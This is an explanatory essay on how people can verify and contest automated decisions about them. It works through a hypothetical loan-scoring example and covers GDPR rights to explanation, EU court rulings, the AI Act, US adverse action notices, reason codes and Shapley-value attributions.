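# How people can check and contest decisions that opaque models make about them

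## What a person would have to check

Lenders use statistical models to score applicants for credit, welfare departments use software to screen claimants, and ride-hailing companies use it to set the price of every trip. These models are often opaque, meaning that the people they affect cannot inspect them, because the organisation keeps them secret, because they are too complex to follow, or both. The Dutch data protection authority, in the notice for its workshop *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making* at the 2026 CPDP privacy conference, observed that automated decisions are rapidly increasing. The affected person (the worker, claimant, borrower or customer) has to find out whether a decision was right and how to overturn it if it was not, but the organisation that uses the model, known as the deployer, holds nearly all of the evidence.

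Until early 2023, an Uber driver in London could check the pay the app offered for a trip, because the passenger's price depended on the trip's distance and duration and Uber kept a fixed share, 20% at first and later 25%. Then Uber introduced dynamic pricing, and the passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary independently of each other (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025, *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*). Both depend on the place, the time, the probability that someone will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose. The app does not show drivers what the passenger paid, and Uber bars them from asking.

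Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) reports that Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in the Indian city of Hyderabad, lost her subsidised rice. The state of Telangana runs a system called Samagra Vedika, which profiles each resident by matching names and addresses across as many as 30 databases. It matched her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, to a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. Families with cars do not qualify for the rice, and in 2021 officials refused to renew her food card.

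The borrower is invented, so that the arithmetic can be in full view.

### One loan, from records to refusal

A person applies for a loan. The lender gathers records, such as payslips, bank statements and a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing histories and sells them to lenders. From the records it takes three inputs: monthly income, monthly debt payments and the number of missed payments. Its model turns these into a score:

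Score = 50 + 10 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 40 × (debt payments ÷ income) − 15 × missed payments

The lender accepts anyone who scores 50 or more. This applicant earns 2,000 euros a month, pays 700 on debts and has one missed payment on file. The score starts at 50, and income adds 20 points. Debts take up 35% of income, which lowers the score by 14 points, and the missed payment lowers it by 15. The total is 50 + 20 − 14 − 15 = 41, so the lender refuses.

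The missed payment belongs to someone else. Without it the score would be 56.

It helps to be exact about what "wrong" means here, and Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, offer definitions. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay. It cannot see the future, so it settles for lending when the probability of repayment, given what it can measure about a person, exceeds some threshold τ. It does not know that probability either, so it uses a model's estimate, and it feeds the model recorded features that may differ from the true ones. Three decisions can therefore come apart:

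- the ideal decision: lend if the person will in fact repay;
- the warranted decision: lend if p(x) > τ, where p is the true probability and x the person's true features;
- the actual decision: lend if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the lender's model and x̃ the features on file.

A lender can do everything properly and still reject someone who would have repaid. The decision is a mistake if judged by its outcome but not if judged by how the lender made it, and a person needs different evidence to check each.

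### Five things that can go wrong

This application failed because of false data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer finance in the United States, lists accounts belonging to another person with the same or a similar name among the common errors in credit reports. In *Credit Checkup* (2024), a survey by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, 44% of the participants who were able to check their credit reports found at least one error, and 27% found one about their debts. The 27% is the more useful figure, because errors such as a misspelled street name don't lead lenders to refuse loans. It may still be too high for the general population, since people who already suspect a problem may be more likely to take part in such a survey.

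Telangana's government had said that cars and houses were wrongly matched in fewer than 5% of cases. After India's Supreme Court ordered a re-check of cancelled cards, officials approved 15,471 of the 205,734 applications they had processed by July 2022, about 7.5%. This is not a direct measure of the error rate, because it covers only people who applied again and may include some whose circumstances had changed.

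A person can spot a false entry by comparing it, along with its date and source, with their own papers. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that a bank can show applicants the record, ask whether it is correct, and rerun the application with any correction.

Suppose the file is clean but the lender's program has a bug, and divides the 700 euros by the 1,300 left after debts instead of by the full 2,000. The debt term then subtracts about 21.5 points, the score comes out at 48.5, and the lender turns away someone who passes under its own rule. Equifax, a large American credit bureau, made a similar kind of miscalculation. It sold inaccurate scores after it let "test code" into a live scoring server, according to the CFPB's case summary, *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025). The National Consumer Law Center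 (2025), an advocacy group, dates the fault to March 2022 and puts the number of consumers with wrong scores in the hundreds of thousands. Reading one's own credit report is a poor defence against this, because every entry in it may be correct. Recomputation, which means independently working out the result again from the same inputs and rules, would catch the error.

The lender might also run a different model from the one it promised. For example, it might tell its regulator that the debt ratio carries a weight of 40 but use a version with a weight of 60. The clean file would then score 49 and fail, and the applicant could not tell this apart from the bug.

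Researchers have studied such swaps in a related market, where companies sell access to a named language model and bill for each request. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) separates substitution, where a seller uses a cheaper model for every request, from dilution, where it does so for only some. An auditor can look for either by comparing many outputs with those of a trusted copy of the promised model. Diluting a small fraction of requests is hard to detect and commercially tempting, according to *API-TAIL* (2026), because it saves the seller money and leaves most responses unchanged. An honest seller may run the promised model in a slightly different set-up from the auditor's, so a mismatch with one trusted copy is weak evidence of a swap.

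A refused borrower has less evidence than any of these auditors, with only one output and no trusted copy of the model to compare it with. Even if an audit reliably showed that a tenth of all decisions came from the cheaper model, the borrower would not know whether theirs was one of them. To find out, they would need a record, made at the time, of which version of the model produced their decision.

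The rule itself may be unlawful or unfair. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces job-discrimination law, over hiring software that had filtered out applicants over 55. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, stresses that the agency could show this only because it could examine outcomes across many applicants. A single applicant would have seen only their own rejection, based on accurate data and correct arithmetic. To show this kind of error, a person needs either the text of the rule, which a lawyer can compare with the statute, or the results of many other people.

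The last thing to check is whether a sound rule fits the person's case. Suppose the applicant did miss the payment, but only because a fault at the bank blocked all transfers that day. The record is true and the rule is sensible, yet the 15 points measure nothing about this borrower. In a medical example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model flags a vegan patient as being at high risk of chronic fatigue, which is reasonable in general because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But this patient has thalassemia, a condition in which the body tends to hold too much iron. In both cases, the model never took the relevant fact as an input, and usually only the affected person has that evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues call it overruling evidence, meaning extra features that change the warranted decision once the decision-maker takes them into account.

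A decision can also be unreliable without any single mistake being to blame. A lender picks one model out of many that fit its data about equally well, and those models can disagree about an individual. Suppose 30 of 100 equally good models would accept the applicant, and the lender's model is in effect a random draw from the 100. If the applicant should be accepted, 70 of the models are wrong, and if the applicant should be refused, 30 are. The lender's model therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant, whichever answer is right. Freiesleben and colleagues think lenders should report that split to the applicant. The lender would have to train many extra models to do so, but the applicant could never produce this evidence alone.

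### Understanding, verifying and contesting

Suppose the lender writes that it refused because of a missed payment. The applicant now understands the decision, at least in the sense of having a reason for it. To verify it, the applicant would have to check that reason against evidence: whose payment was it, and does the formula really give 41? To contest it is to seek a correction or reversal. (Contesting looks back at a decision already made, whereas recourse, in the philosophical literature, is what a person can do to get a better one next time.)

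Stewart argues that scholars and lawmakers have worked mostly on helping people understand decisions, and have treated the rest as if it followed from understanding. A person who learns that their risk score was 0.73 has an explanation but no way to test it. Stewart lists five points where a challenge can fail: the person may get no reason, get a reason without evidence, have evidence but nowhere to take it, reach a forum that has no standards for success, or win without anything changing.

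Bismillah Bee completed many of these checks. With help from a non-profit, she traced the car's registration number to its real owner. Officials agreed that the algorithm was wrong but still refused her, saying her family's income was over the limit, which the reporters say was untrue. In January 2024, more than seven years after she lost the card, she was still waiting.

In the US, credit bureaus must by law reinvestigate entries that borrowers dispute. Equifax processes about 765,000 disputes a month. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) found that in the vast majority of them, Equifax accepted, without any review, the answer of the company that had supplied the entry, and that it relied on this answer even when the consumer's documents called it into question. The answer was typically a two-digit code. Equifax settled without admitting or denying these findings.

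Stewart coded 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions by how much evidence the challengers had obtained. Among the 120 resolved cases, challengers with full or partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and those with none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart notes that this does not show that access causes success, because the cases that reach a court are not a fair sample. The coding also makes the comparison less reliable. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could state a specific, testable claim and no access if their claim stayed general, so a good claim could itself count as access to evidence. The comparison also leaves out 17 of the 28 cases without access, which were still running.

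Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn the decision. For the borrower, a letter from the creditor confirming that the missed payment belongs to a stranger's account ought to be enough for a review. To overturn the refusal, the borrower must also show that the score without that payment is at least 50, which requires either the formula or a lender willing to run it again.

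### Why the workings stay out of sight

Burrell's article *How the machine thinks* traces opacity in machine learning to three sources: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical skill in the person looking, and the nature and scale of machine learning itself. Disclosure removes only some of these obstacles. If the lender published its formula, anyone comfortable with percentages could redo the sum. In Telangana, the IT department refused to release Samagra Vedika's source code, saying that the company behind the system had rights over the code. Even a full release would have meant little to Bee without a programmer to help. When a model has millions of learned numbers, a programmer may not understand it either.

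Frequent changes to a model also make its past decisions harder to check. A lender that retrains its model every month can rerun a March application in response to a June complaint only if it kept the March model and data. Tests of the current model won't find a fault that has since disappeared.

When a model sets terms for each person separately, people lose the easiest check, which is to compare their terms with someone else's. Under Uber's old tariff, two London drivers could compare trips of the same distance and duration, and a difference in fare pointed to a mistake. Now a difference may come from the time of day, the pick-up point or one of the undisclosed factors, so it isn't enough to show a mistake.

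### The proposed answers

Four remedies dominate the debate. With a legal right to reasons, the borrower would learn that a missed payment counted against them. A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have altered the decision, in this case that the lender would have accepted the borrower without the missed payment. Access to data and code lets people or their advisers inspect the system themselves. Uber drivers have sought such access in court, and campaigners in Spain sought it for the software that decides an electricity subsidy. In the newest proposal, which is cryptographic, the deployer publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model without revealing it, and later supplies a zero-knowledge proof that this model produced the score, which discloses nothing else about the model. These remedies catch different errors. A proof that the formula gives 41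 on the recorded inputs would not help our borrower, because the stranger's missed payment is one of those inputs.

Some philosophers doubt that individuals should have to check these decisions themselves. Huang and Grote report their arguments that explanations are costly, that requiring them holds algorithms to a standard human institutions do not meet, and that laypeople lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to use them. Independent bodies could instead establish that a model is safe, much as they do in medicine. Huang and Grote object that this ignores the individual's agency. The loan example gives some support to both sides. An inspector could approve the formula and test the program on a thousand files without learning that one missed payment was in the wrong file. The applicant would spot the error at once if the lender showed them the entry, but would then need time to prove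 it and someone at the lender to read the proof.

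## The right to an explanation in European law

When a computer alone refuses someone a loan in the European Union, the applicant has a legal right to learn how it reached that result. The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. The best argument for relying on it is that applicants know whether the facts about them are true, so they can spot mistakes once the lender explains in plain words which facts it used. This does not require the lender to publish its code or the applicant to read it.

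People have long contested human decisions by disputing the reasons given for them. If a manager tells an employee that she lost her bonus because she missed a meeting in May, she can answer that she was in hospital that day, without anyone having to know how the manager's mind works. A duty to give reasons also encourages organisations to keep old models and data before anyone complains, in case a later check needs them.

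### What the GDPR contains

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions, those made without meaningful human involvement, that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person get human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

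Article 15 of the GDPR lets people demand the data that an organisation holds about them, through what is called an access request. Article 15(1)(h) also lets a person subject to a solely automated decision demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Neither article contains the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, one of the regulation's introductory passages, which help courts interpret the law but are not binding. Goodman and Flaxman told machine-learning researchers in 2016 that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right exists. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining why it reached a particular decision, and they thought the GDPR required only the first. One of their reasons was that the phrase about meaningful information also appears in Articles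 13 and 14, which cover the notices that organisations give when they collect data, before there is any decision to explain. They also noted that legislators had considered putting a right to explanation in the binding text but left it in the recital.

Selbst and Powles replied the same year that information is "meaningful" only if the person can use it, and that the GDPR lets people use it to contest the decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation are so distinct. The loan example supports this doubt for simple models, because an applicant who has the formula and their own three inputs can work out the 41 points. The distinction matters much more for a model with millions of learned numbers. The disagreement lasted until the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on the question in 2025.

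### SCHUFA and the missing decision-maker

Before that, the Court had to decide who owes the information. A borrower, called OQ in the court papers, was refused a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, gave the lender unfavourable information. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to delete entries OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

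If SCHUFA was right, OQ had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender did not know how the score was produced and SCHUFA, which did, had not made the decision. On 7 December 2023 the Court rejected that position (case C-634/21), holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the referring German court, banks almost always refused consumer loans to people with low scores. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which binds an organisation even if the affected person never invokes it.

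A refused borrower can therefore request an explanation from the company that produced the score. The ruling does not settle how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the rule to apply. A bank whose staff overrule the score in a fifth of cases could argue that the rule does not cover it, and a borrower who sees only their own refusal has no figures to dispute this. It is also disputed whether that kind of human review does any good.

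### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The second case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit standing as too low. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian court found in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give the customer either meaningful information about the logic of the assessment or adequate reasons why it could not. The court that had to enforce this decision did not know what to order the company to do, so it asked the Court of Justice.

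The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 (case C-203/22) that a company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in an automated decision, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. The Court suggested that the company could do this by telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation.

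This settles the scholars' argument mostly in favour of Selbst and Powles. The Court requires an explanation of the decision about the individual customer, so that the customer can challenge it. General information about credit scoring would not meet that standard.

The point about algorithms also serves applicants. If the lender in the loan example sent only its formula, the applicant would learn that a missed payment lowers the score by 15 points but not that the lender had counted one against them, which is the fact they need. With a large model they would learn even less. To recompute a score, however, someone needs both the formula and the recorded inputs. The Court set its minimum by what a person can understand, so an explanation can meet it without containing enough to check the arithmetic.

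The Dun & Bradstreet ruling also covered trade secrets. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal one must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. A country may not have a rule that generally denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The company that benefits from secrecy therefore no longer decides what stays secret, which is a large improvement on SCHUFA's position towards OQ. However, this helps only people who get as far as an authority or a court, and few will do that over 10 euros a month.

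The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. Its ruling binds other courts that face a similar question, but companies still had to work out what to write in their letters.

### What the Dutch regulator expects

The Dutch data protection authority tried to answer that in draft guidelines on 21 April 2026, with a public consultation until 26 May. The law firm Hogan Lovells summarises them in *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). The authority wants organisations to explain themselves twice. They should give a general explanation unprompted, usually before the decision, for instance when someone fills in an application form. It covers the categories of data that the organisation may use and the overall weight of each factor. The specific explanation comes on request, typically in answer to an access request, and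 deals with one person's decision. It should contain:

- the personal data that served as factors;
- the essential elements of the algorithm, such as the weight of each factor in this decision, the steps the algorithm took and any intermediate scores or categories;
- how the data relate to the outcome.

The authority says explanations should let people verify that the data are accurate and the processing lawful, and then use their rights to human intervention and to challenge the decision. For complex models, it discusses listing the most important factors or stating how the data would have to change for a different outcome, but it warns that organisations may have to add more information to either. It recommends giving a short overview first, with the detail a click away. It also cites an Amsterdam court that found words like "may", "could" and "possibly" unclear in an explanation, which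 rules out the familiar statement that the factors behind a refusal may include the applicant's payment history.

The authority's position on secrecy is similar to the Court's. Organisations can limit an explanation to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the system, but a general worry about either is not enough, and neither reason justifies giving no explanation at all. Hogan Lovells reports that an organisation must tell the person that it has limited the explanation, and why.

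The document is a draft, and a national regulator's guidelines do not bind the courts, but it is the most concrete description available of what a good explanation contains.

### A sufficient letter

Under the draft's standard, the lender in the loan example could write something like this:

> Our computer system refused your loan application on 3 March. No employee took part in the decision. You scored 41 points and needed 50. Every applicant starts with 50 points. Your monthly income of 2,000 euros, which we took from your payslips, added 20. Your monthly debt payments of 700 euros, which we took from your bank statements, are 35% of your income and subtracted 14. One missed payment, which our credit bureau reported as 60 euros owed to a phone company on 1 October, subtracted 15. Without it you would have scored 56, and we would have given you the loan. If any of this is wrong, or if we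 should know something else about your situation, you can write to us, and an employee with the power to change the decision will look at your application again. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

The sentence about the phone company is the most useful, because an applicant who has never been that company's customer can learn from it what has happened and whom to write to. Article 15 of the GDPR supports this level of detail, since it also gives people the right to any available information about where their data came from.

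The same kind of letter would expose some of the other errors from the loan example. One bug divides debt payments by the income left after making them. An accurate letter would show payments of 700 euros as 54% of an income of 2,000, which anyone with a calculator can see is wrong. If the lender gave only the points, 21.5 for debts, the applicant could not see the mistake, so the Dutch authority is right to ask for intermediate steps. If the missed payment was real but the bank's own fault had caused it, the applicant would know from the letter which day to get a statement about.

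A letter is less useful for detecting the swapped model, which gives the debt ratio a weight of 60 instead of the promised 40. The letter would show a 21-point deduction for debts, and its sums would add up. The applicant could find the discrepancy only by comparing the letter with the general explanation that came with the application form, and only if that explanation gave numbers, because a statement like "Your debts play an important role" is true of both models.

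An explanation would reveal a crude unlawful rule, such as a lender deducting points for being over 55, because the lender would have to write that down. If the lender instead deducts points for a postcode where most residents belong to one ethnic group, the explanation would list the postcode, but the applicant would learn nothing about how the rule affects other applicants.

If the lender persuaded a court that its weights were a trade secret, it could remove the points from the letter and keep the three facts, their sources, and the statement that it would have lent the money without the missed payment. Secrecy interferes much less with checking the data than with checking the calculation, because the applicant would still catch the stranger's debt but would have no chance of catching the bug.

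A lender could also follow the Court's suggestion about changed data in an unhelpful way. It could write that the applicant would have got the loan with debt payments of 250 euros instead of 700. This is correct, since the debts would then take off 5 points and the total would be exactly 50. An applicant who received only that sentence would start paying off debts and would not learn about the phone company.

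However clearly the letter is worded, the applicant cannot confirm that it is accurate, because the lender writes it. The ruling requires the lender to describe what it actually did, but the lender may get this wrong without lying. For example, if the software that writes the letters uses last month's weights while the decisions use newer ones, the letters can give false reasons. Supporters of the right to reasons can answer that a regulator can punish a false statement to a customer, whereas a lender that gives no reasons leaves nothing to investigate. That is a fair answer, but it depends on someone checking whether the letters are true.

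### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's right to an explanation does not apply when a human plays a meaningful part in the decision. For example, if a caseworker considers a risk score and then refuses a benefit, the decision is not solely automated. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, covers some of these cases. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, people can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal effects or affect them to a similar degree, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

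The right covers only "high-risk" systems in Annex III of the Act. That list includes systems for credit scoring, recruitment, managing workers and deciding on public benefits, but not for setting prices in shops. Platform workers such as ride-hailing drivers have further rights under a separate EU directive. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the refused borrower would still rely on the GDPR. Article 86 does not include a right to contest the decision, so a person who gets an explanation under it must use another legal route to do so.

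It is hard to say whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed a large part of the law because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main duties for Annex III systems, in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amending regulation neither changes nor postpones it, so it has formally applied since August 2026.

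But the postponed sections include Article 6, which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists.

The lender has a better argument in Article 111(2). As amended, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already in service before the Chapter III date only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, this exempts every lender from Article 86 today, and a lender that never redesigns its system stays exempt after 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The preamble to the amending regulation describes this grace period mainly as time for providers, the companies that supply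 the systems, so a court could decide that it was not meant to suspend individuals' rights. The literal reading seems more likely to prevail.

The law firm Cobalt (2026) notes that the regulation does not clarify which design changes are substantial enough to end that exemption. This uncertainty matters to lenders that retrain their models every month. For now, a person who wants an explanation would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

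### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The GDPR is also under revision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws, including a new version of Article 22. The current article gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. The proposed version would have stated that organisations may make such decisions on the same three grounds. It would also have let a lender treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could make the same decision.

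Supporters have a reasonable point about that last change. A human could in principle assess any loan application, as bank clerks long did. If "necessary" means that no human could do the job, the contract exception covers almost nothing, and lenders have to rely on consent from people who have little choice but to give it. The change would have kept the safeguards in the third paragraph, including the right to contest. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) records the Commission's assurance that it did not intend to weaken protections.

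EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the proposal turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, and that it gives companies much more discretion. The second objection looks stronger. A rule that allows a practice on only three grounds still forbids it otherwise, so the new wording alone would have changed few outcomes. The looser test of necessity would have mattered more. At present, a borrower can argue that a refusal was unlawful from the start because the lender did not need to leave the decision to a machine. The proposal would have removed that argument, so the borrower could have contested only the result.

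The governments of the member states, which negotiate in the Council, did not support the proposed change to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the change appeared to have been dropped from the Council's first compromise text early in the year. Some advocates of reform were disappointed with the Council's handling of the GDPR in general. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that much of what remained of the reforms had moved into recitals and regulators' guidance. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's account of it, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, covers the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22, which is consistent with the change having stayed out but does not prove it.

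Two European Parliament committees published a joint draft report in June, which largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled many amendments, and the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 of those on the GDPR and online privacy for its *Ranking* (2026). Parliament should settle its position in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the final negotiations can begin only then. Until they end, the current Article 22 remains the law, along with the Court's interpretation of it.

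The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, has already loosened its version. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions that let organisations make solely automated decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including their own legitimate interests. The stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A British lender therefore no longer has to show that it needed to automate a refusal. But it must give the borrower information about the decision, let them respond, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. The Act's binding text includes the duty to inform, whereas in the EU the Court of Justice had to establish that duty by interpreting the GDPR.

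## Reason notices in American law and how they are computed

Applicants refused credit in the United States have been entitled to a statement of reasons since the 1970s, whether a person or a machine made the decision. This right comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender that refuses credit, closes an account or worsens its terms must send an adverse action notice that either gives the principal reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to send the notice.

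The best argument for this system is that American applicants routinely get a letter explaining a refusal, without having to know they have a right to one. OQ, the German borrower, litigated as far as the Court of Justice to learn about a score. Lenders who know they must explain every refusal also have a reason not to discriminate, and applicants who learn the reasons can improve their finances or point out a mistake.

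### What the notice contains

The official commentary on the rule, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender scored. The lender may not leave out a principal factor because it looks odd. If the lender denied the loan because of the age of the applicant's car, the notice must list the age of the car. Under Regulation B, the lender may not state only that the applicant missed the qualifying score.

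The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". Lenders typically keep a numbered list of such phrases, which is why the industry calls them reason codes. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), covers the data behind the reasons. A lender that relied on a credit bureau's report must say so and disclose any credit score it used, generally with up to four key factors that lowered the score. Credit Plainly's consumer guide *Adverse Action Notice* explains that the applicant can then request a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute its entries. Employers, landlords and insurers who act on consumer reports must also give this notice, but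 they don't have to provide the ECOA's statement of reasons.

In the loan example, an American notice might list "delinquent credit obligations", "income" and "debt in relation to income", and name the bureau. The applicant would order the report, find the stranger's unpaid phone bill and dispute it. This takes one more step than it did with the European letter, which named the phone company. The dispute would also go through the bureau's process, and the CFPB found that Equifax mostly accepted what the supplier of the entry told it. If the dispute succeeds, neither law requires the lender to reconsider the refusal, so the applicant has to apply again.

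The notice would not reveal the bug that divides debts by the wrong income, because it would give the same reason, "debt in relation to income", whether the lender had subtracted 14 points or 21.5.

Some records also fall outside the FCRA. According to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), refused borrowers have the right to get a copy of their rental history and dispute it if the lender got it from a reporting company, but generally not if the lender worked it out from their own bank statements.

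### From points to reasons

A lender's scoring model gives an applicant 20 points for income, and the lender refuses credit. Whether income is a reason for the refusal depends on how many points other people get for it, so the lender needs a reference applicant, whose points on each input are the average that some group earned. The lender subtracts the applicant's points from these averages and ranks the shortfalls. The largest ones become the reasons in the notice.

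The commentary describes two acceptable comparison groups: everyone who applied, or only those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The results can differ a good deal. Suppose one lender's average applicant earns 2,800 euros a month, spends 20% of it on debts and has no missed payments, which gives a score of 70. A second lender has richer customers, and its average applicant earns 4,000 euros, spends 30% on debts, has no missed payments and scores 78. A third lender uses only applicants who just passed. The typical applicant in that group earns 1,600 euros, spends 40% on debts, has no missed payments and scores 50.

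| Input | Applicant's points | Reference scoring 70 | Reference scoring 78 | Reference scoring 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +20 | +28 (8 lost) | +40 (20 lost) | +16 (4 gained) |
| Debt ratio | −14 | −8 (6 lost) | −12 (2 lost) | −16 (2 gained) |
| Missed payment | −15 | 0 (15 lost) | 0 (15 lost) | 0 (15 lost) |
| Total, with the starting 50 | 41 | 70 (29 lost) | 78 (37 lost) | 50 (9 lost) |

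The formula, the applicant and the refusal are the same in every column, but the reasons change with the reference used for comparison. When the reference scores 70, the missed payment comes first, then income, then debt. When it scores 78, income comes first, and the applicant might reasonably conclude that they need a better-paid job. When the applicant is compared with people who only just passed, the missed payment is the only reason.

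An applicant who wants to contest a refusal learns most from a comparison with people who only just passed, because it isolates what kept the applicant below the cutoff. A comparison with all applicants shows where the person is weaker than others, including on points that would not have mattered. The commentary allows either method, or any other with substantially similar results, and the applicant cannot tell which one the lender used.

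If a model has three inputs and the notice has room for four reasons, the notice will always include the false entry. With 30 inputs, the notice could leave it out. The lender is not allowed to omit a principal reason, but the choice of reference partly determines which reasons are principal. A lender with wealthy customers could find four larger shortfalls and never mention the missed payment.

### Shapley values

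The subtraction works because the formula is a simple sum, in which a missed payment lowers every applicant's score by 15 points. Machine-learning models rarely work this way. Suppose the lender adds a rule that takes another 20 points from anyone who has a missed payment and spends more than 30% of income on debts. The applicant's score drops to 21, 49 points below the reference score of 70. The missed payment and the debts jointly cause the extra 20-point loss, so subtraction can't determine how much of it is due to each.

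One way to find out is to start with the reference applicant and replace their inputs with the real applicant's, one at a time. If the missed payment goes in before the debts, it lowers the score by 15 points, and the debts then lower it by 26 because they trigger the new rule. If the debts go in first, they lower it by 6 and the missed payment lowers it by 35. The order is arbitrary, so the Shapley value of an input is its average effect over all possible orders. (The economist Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members.) The missed payment comes before the debts in three of the six orders, so its share is 25 points. The debts' share is 16 and income's is 8, which brings the total to 49.

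In general, let v(S) be the score when the inputs in a set S take the applicant's values and the rest keep the reference's. With n inputs in all, the points lost to input i are

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S) − v(S with i added)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Shapley's formula is the only way to divide the gap that meets four conditions. The shares always add up to the whole gap, an input that never changes the score gets nothing, two inputs that always have the same effect get equal shares, and the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of the shares for each. For a model that is a simple sum, the formula gives the same numbers as the table, so it is a natural extension of what lenders already did.

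It also has three weaknesses for this purpose. It still depends on the choice of a reference applicant. It needs the score for every combination of inputs, which means more than a billion scores for 30 inputs, so software estimates the values by sampling or uses shortcuts for particular types of model. And other attribution methods can rank the inputs differently for the same refusal.

The shares are also easy to misread. Removing the missed payment would raise the score from 21 to 56, because the 20-point penalty would go as well. An applicant who saw a share of 25 for the missed payment might expect a score of only 46, which would still be too low for approval, and so might not dispute the entry that led to the refusal.

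### The CFPB's two circulars

The CFPB first addressed such models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The bureau took the view that lenders must give specific reasons whatever technology they use. A lender may not use a complex algorithm if that leaves it unable to give accurate reasons, and failing to understand its own methods is no defence. In a footnote, the bureau added that explanation methods applied after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. The footnote matters to borrowers because a notice based on a poor approximation can lead them to check the wrong thing.

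The following year, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed the sample form that many lenders use, which has a checklist of common reasons. Lenders must not tick the closest item if it isn't the real reason. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, the notice should probably give details such as the type of shop or goods, not just "purchasing history". A nurse wrongly listed in a database as a professional gambler can correct the error only if the notice mentions the profession.

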